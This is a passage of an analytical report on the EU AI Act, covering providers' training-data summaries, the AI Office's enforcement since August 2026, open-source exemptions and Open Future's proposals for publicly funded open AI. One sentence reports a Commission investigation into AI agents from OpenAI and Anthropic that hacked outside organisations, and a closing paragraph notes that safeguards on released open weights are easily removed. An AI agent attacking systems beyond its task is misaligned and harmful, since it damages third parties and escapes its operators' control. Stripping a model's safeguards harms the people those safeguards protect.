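| Amazon | 1 | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |
| IBM | 0 | – | – | 4 |

The group counted 46 missing summaries but calls the count preliminary. Some of the gaps may not be breaches, because one summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for each. Google's 14 missing summaries include those for its video generator Veo 3.1 and several versions of Gemini, and Anthropic's include those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

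In August the researchers found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December they had also found summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The highest grades still go to small or open projects, including Apertus and the French company Pleias.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether particular works were in the training data. Rightsholders who suspect that a summary omits information about their works will have to use other remedies, such as mediation or the courts.

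The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine.

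The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone over a training-data summary. The prospect of fines seems to have led companies to publish summaries, but it has done less to improve their content. A company that published a vague summary and answered the Commission's informal questions may not have received a formal request. An order to one large provider to publish its list of domains would be a good test of whether the Office intends to enforce the template's details.

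The AI Office also has more urgent work than training data. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, which *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described as the first test of enforcement.

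In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but kept the timetable for general-purpose models, even though companies had asked for more time, as IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports. The Commission reserved the right to review the template before enforcement began but does not seem to have revised it. Providers may leave gaps in summaries for models released before August 2025 where information is unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve, if they explain why.

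## Open-source exemptions and proposals for public AI

The AI Act requires developers of open-source models, like other providers, to publish a training-data summary, but it exempts most of them from several other duties. Open Future lobbied for lighter rules for open development and then criticised the exemption that legislators adopted. Since 2025 it has also argued that the EU should help fund open models.

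### Drafting the exemption

In 2022, while legislators were still working on the Act, two capable models appeared under open licences: BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,200 researchers, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Anyone could build them into products, including those the Act treats as high-risk. Open-source advocates feared that scattered teams of developers could not comply with rules written for companies and might become liable for uses they did not control. Many civil society groups feared instead that general-purpose models would escape regulation.

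In January 2023, a month after the member states agreed their position, Open Future compared three drafts of the Act and found none of them satisfactory. The Commission's original proposal regulated high-risk uses without distinguishing between open and closed development. The member states' text covered general-purpose systems but exempted small companies and providers that ruled out high-risk uses. An open-source developer might have qualified by choosing a licence that forbids such uses, though it was unclear who would enforce it. Parliament's legal affairs committee wanted to exempt open-source systems until someone supplied them for payment, and then to put most of the burden on the supplier.

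Open Future preferred Mozilla's idea of exempting open-source models that were not commercial services, as long as their developers published the information that others needed to comply when building on them. Developers would document a model once, at release, and would not be responsible for every later use.

Parliament's position of June 2023 imposed duties on every foundation model, open or closed. The next month, Open Future and five other organisations responded with *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The others were EleutherAI, a research group that began as a volunteer project; LAION, a non-profit that publishes training datasets; Creative Commons; Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets; and GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* presented the paper as a resource for the final negotiations.

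The signatories proposed two tiers of duties. Baseline duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment would apply to every foundation model on the market or in service. Heavier duties would apply only to models that companies deployed commercially or that exceeded a threshold set by the AI Office.

The signatories accepted the documentation requirement because open projects need documentation anyway to attract contributors, but they considered several other duties unworkable for volunteers. A quality management system normally requires a final product, which determines the standards to meet, and staff who know both the law and the technology. A volunteer project that releases a model for research often has neither. Outside auditors would be expensive and, in their view, unnecessary for many models, since independent experts can examine an open model more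 easily than a closed one. Parliament also wanted providers to keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI had worked for nearly three years before it became a legal entity that could take on such a duty.

The argument about quality management is persuasive. The one about auditors is less so, because experts who can examine a model may not do so. The paper also left unclear which developers its own baseline would cover. EleutherAI and its co-signatories asked legislators to confirm that posting components in a public repository did not count as placing them on the market, and they objected to leaving foundation models out of the open-source exemption. Under that interpretation, a group that only uploaded a model might have been exempt from the baseline too.

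### What open models escape

The final Act has two tiers, as the joint paper proposed, and adds an exemption for open models. The table is based on Osborne's (2025) summary in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. The Act generally treats a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
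|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| An EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

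A separate exemption for open-source AI systems, meaning finished applications, has almost no effect. It does not cover prohibited systems, high-risk systems or those with transparency duties, such as chatbots. As Osborne points out, the remaining systems had no obligations to begin with.

To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a provider must publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely, and the provider may not charge for the model or otherwise monetise it. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it is limited to research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies with very large numbers of users. The usual licence for Meta's Llama models therefore does not qualify, because it requires companies with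 more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

### Keller's and Tarkowski's objections

Within days of the political agreement in December 2023, Keller welcomed the two tiers in Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) but objected to the open-source exemption that negotiators had attached to them. He argued that the lower tier consisted largely of documentation that any well-run open project would produce anyway. Exempting open models from it could leave them less documented than closed ones, and would give companies that wanted to avoid disclosure a reason to use an open licence. He proposed keeping the exemption for systems and removing it for models, but the negotiators did not do so.

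Open Future wanted developers to earn an exemption by documenting their models, but the Act exempted them from the documentation itself. However, Keller probably exaggerated the incentive to abuse this exemption. If the duties are as easy to meet as he said, a company gains little by avoiding them unless it has something to hide. The public doesn't lose much either, because the documentation goes only to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model. Those companies lose the most, since they may not learn how the provider tested the model or selected its data, and they cannot work this out from the weights.

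Keller had given the legislators some credit for requiring more than an open licence. He took this as a sign that they understood open-washing, the practice of calling a model open source while withholding what others need to study or rebuild it. In Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024), Tarkowski replied in effect that they had not required enough openness about data. A provider can meet every condition without releasing its training data, and under the Act's recitals its model still counts as having "high levels of transparency and openness". Tarkowski named Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral's models as supposedly open models that came with barely any information about their data.

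Access to training data can help explain a model's behaviour. When the photo app Lensa produced sexualised pictures of women, a reporter searched LAION's public dataset, on which the underlying model had been trained, and found images that encouraged this behaviour. The weights alone would not have revealed them. Tarkowski acknowledged that open models would still need a training-data summary, but he doubted that it would include everything a good dataset description should. The template that followed does not require all of this information, although open projects have published some of the best summaries.

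The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the American non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, takes a more lenient view of withheld data. Its Brussels representative, who had worked on the Act's exemption in an earlier job, explained why in a discussion of OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*. Training data may contain personal information, and a work's copyright status can differ between countries. If a model counted as open only when all its data was open, a single copyrighted image included by accident could disqualify every model trained on that dataset. OSI's definition therefore lets developers withhold data they cannot share if they describe it in enough detail for others to build something similar.

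A critic in the same discussion answered that this leaves plenty of room for bad-faith compliance. OSI's representative knew of no model that met the definition without releasing its data. That suggests companies were not yet exploiting the gap, but also that the legal obstacles to sharing data can often be overcome.

Open Future's later position is closer to OSI's than readers of Tarkowski's article might expect. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) calls for open training data "wherever possible", with full documentation of sources and composition. It also asks the Commission to confirm that the text and data mining exceptions cover AI training, and that research organisations may share the datasets they prepare under those exceptions. Such confirmation would remove one of OSI's objections for some developers, but rightsholders who already dispute that the exceptions cover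 generative AI would oppose it.

### What Open Future means by public AI

A disclosure rule does not help developers who cannot afford to train a model. Open Future proposes public AI to address this. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI systems with "transparent governance, public accountability, open and equitable access to core components" and clearly defined public functions. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned this white paper and the 2026 brief. Open Future helped launch the brief at a European Parliament event hosted by two MEPs.

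The white paper ranks projects on a six-level scale of how public they are, based on their openness, purpose and degree of public control. PyTorch, a free software library that Meta developed, is at the lowest level. Alia, a Spanish language model that a public research centre trained on its own supercomputer, is at the highest. The EU's AI factories, which are public supercomputers adapted for AI, are only at the third level because closed commercial projects can use them too. The scale is useful because public money alone is not enough for a high rank. But "public control" can mean anything from state ownership to coordinating private companies, so a government could describe a fairly ordinary subsidy as public AI.

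Sieker and colleagues want fully open projects and universities to have guaranteed access to public computing power, with conditions on its use. They propose data commons run by trusted public institutions, with some datasets open to everyone and others restricted to protect privacy or prevent companies from taking the value without giving anything back. They also propose at least one permanently open "capstone" model at or near the frontier, along with smaller models for particular languages and fields.

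Governments would pay for much of this, including running the capstone model once it was in use. Private partners would share the cost of computing, which the white paper describes as too expensive for most states to fund alone. A public institution, or more likely a network of them, would coordinate the work. The white paper describes several possible designs, including a "BBC for AI" and a "CERN for AI", but does not recommend one over the others.

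Tarkowski and Sieker propose stricter openness conditions for models than the Act's. Publicly funded developers would have to release code as well as weights and architecture, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model. Companies that benefit from public resources would have to apply the same principles to products they derive from those resources.

### What the EU has funded

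The table compares these proposals with EU spending. Most figures come from Tarkowski and Sieker, but those for gigafactories and EUROPA come from later sources.

| Area | Open Future's proposal | EU support by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Priority for open models and public purposes | 19 AI factories selected; €1 billion committed to gigafactories |
| Data | A publicly governed European data commons | €336 million for 14 data spaces, where organisations share data voluntarily |
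| Models | A family of permanently open models near the frontier, plus smaller ones | €88 million for four language projects, including nearly €40 million for OpenEuroLLM; computing time for EUROPA |

EUROPA comes closest to the capstone model. In February 2026 the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* announced a competition to train a single frontier model. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won in June with a plan for an open-source model of more than 400 billion parameters covering all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* reports that the consortium will receive up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year. Open Future's *Purpose, Not Power* had already described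 the commitment to open frontier models as consistent with the white paper. Whether EUROPA meets Open Future's standard will depend largely on what it releases besides the weights.

An earlier EU competition required less of its four winners, who could either release their models under an "open-source" licence for non-commercial use or publish only their research findings. A model released under a non-commercial licence would not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption.

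The largest plans are for gigafactories, data centres with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories. They were central to the €200 billion AI investment plan that the Commission announced in February 2025, but Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026) explains that €150 billion of that was a pledge from industry. When bidding opened in July 2026 for up to seven gigafactories, the EU had committed only about €1 billion towards an expected €30 billion, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). A further €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget.

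The EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of each facility's computing infrastructure, rather than pay for construction, and participating states must at least match this. In Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), Warso warned that operators might still need American cloud companies as their main customers. The rules allow such customers, and the services they sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from some of the tender's sovereignty conditions. Warso acknowledged that Open Future had itself called for using public procurement to steer private investment, but she questioned whether Europe should support facilities of this size before anyone had shown that European users needed them.

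The tender has made slow progress. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the first deadline extension followed a lack of bids. In November, EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, moved the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027 to let member states complete their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports another extension, to 30 December, apparently for the other lot.

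### Cost, speed and the lead of private laboratories

Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $19 billion in the EU. Tarkowski and Sieker accept that Europe cannot match US investment, and that money spent on AI cannot go to other needs. They want the EU to fund only uses with a demonstrated benefit and to share costs with countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and India. They add that many public services need only small models, and that maintaining common software is cheap. France, for example, committed €32 million to support scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. These arguments make a good case for the smaller projects, but the flagship models would cost far more, and the brief does not estimate how much.

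A public model could also be out of date soon after its release. Sieker and colleagues raise this problem and recommend investing in skilled people and small models as well. Skills should stay useful longer than any particular model. There is also reason to doubt that the EU would move quickly, since nearly two years after announcing its gigafactories it has not selected a consortium.

Open Future's answer is weakest on private laboratories' lead. Tarkowski and Sieker want the flagship models to be "state of the art" but concede that matching the best commercial models may be neither feasible nor desirable. They cite DeepSeek and K2-Think as evidence that developers can build capable models with relatively limited resources, using techniques such as distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger, stronger one. But if an American or Chinese company owns the stronger model,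 Europe remains behind and still depends on foreign developers, which public AI is supposed to prevent.

A public model could be valuable even if it isn't the best. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models for national-security reasons, then lifted the restrictions within weeks. A somewhat weaker open model running on European computers would have remained available during the suspension.

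The same permanence is also a danger. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* points out that developers cannot recall released model weights, and that users can remove a model's safeguards with minimal effort. Sieker and colleagues recommend public funding for open safety research and tools. These could help developers identify a dangerous model before release, but could not reverse the release of one they missed. Such a mistake would be most serious with the near-frontier models that Open Future most wants the EU to build.
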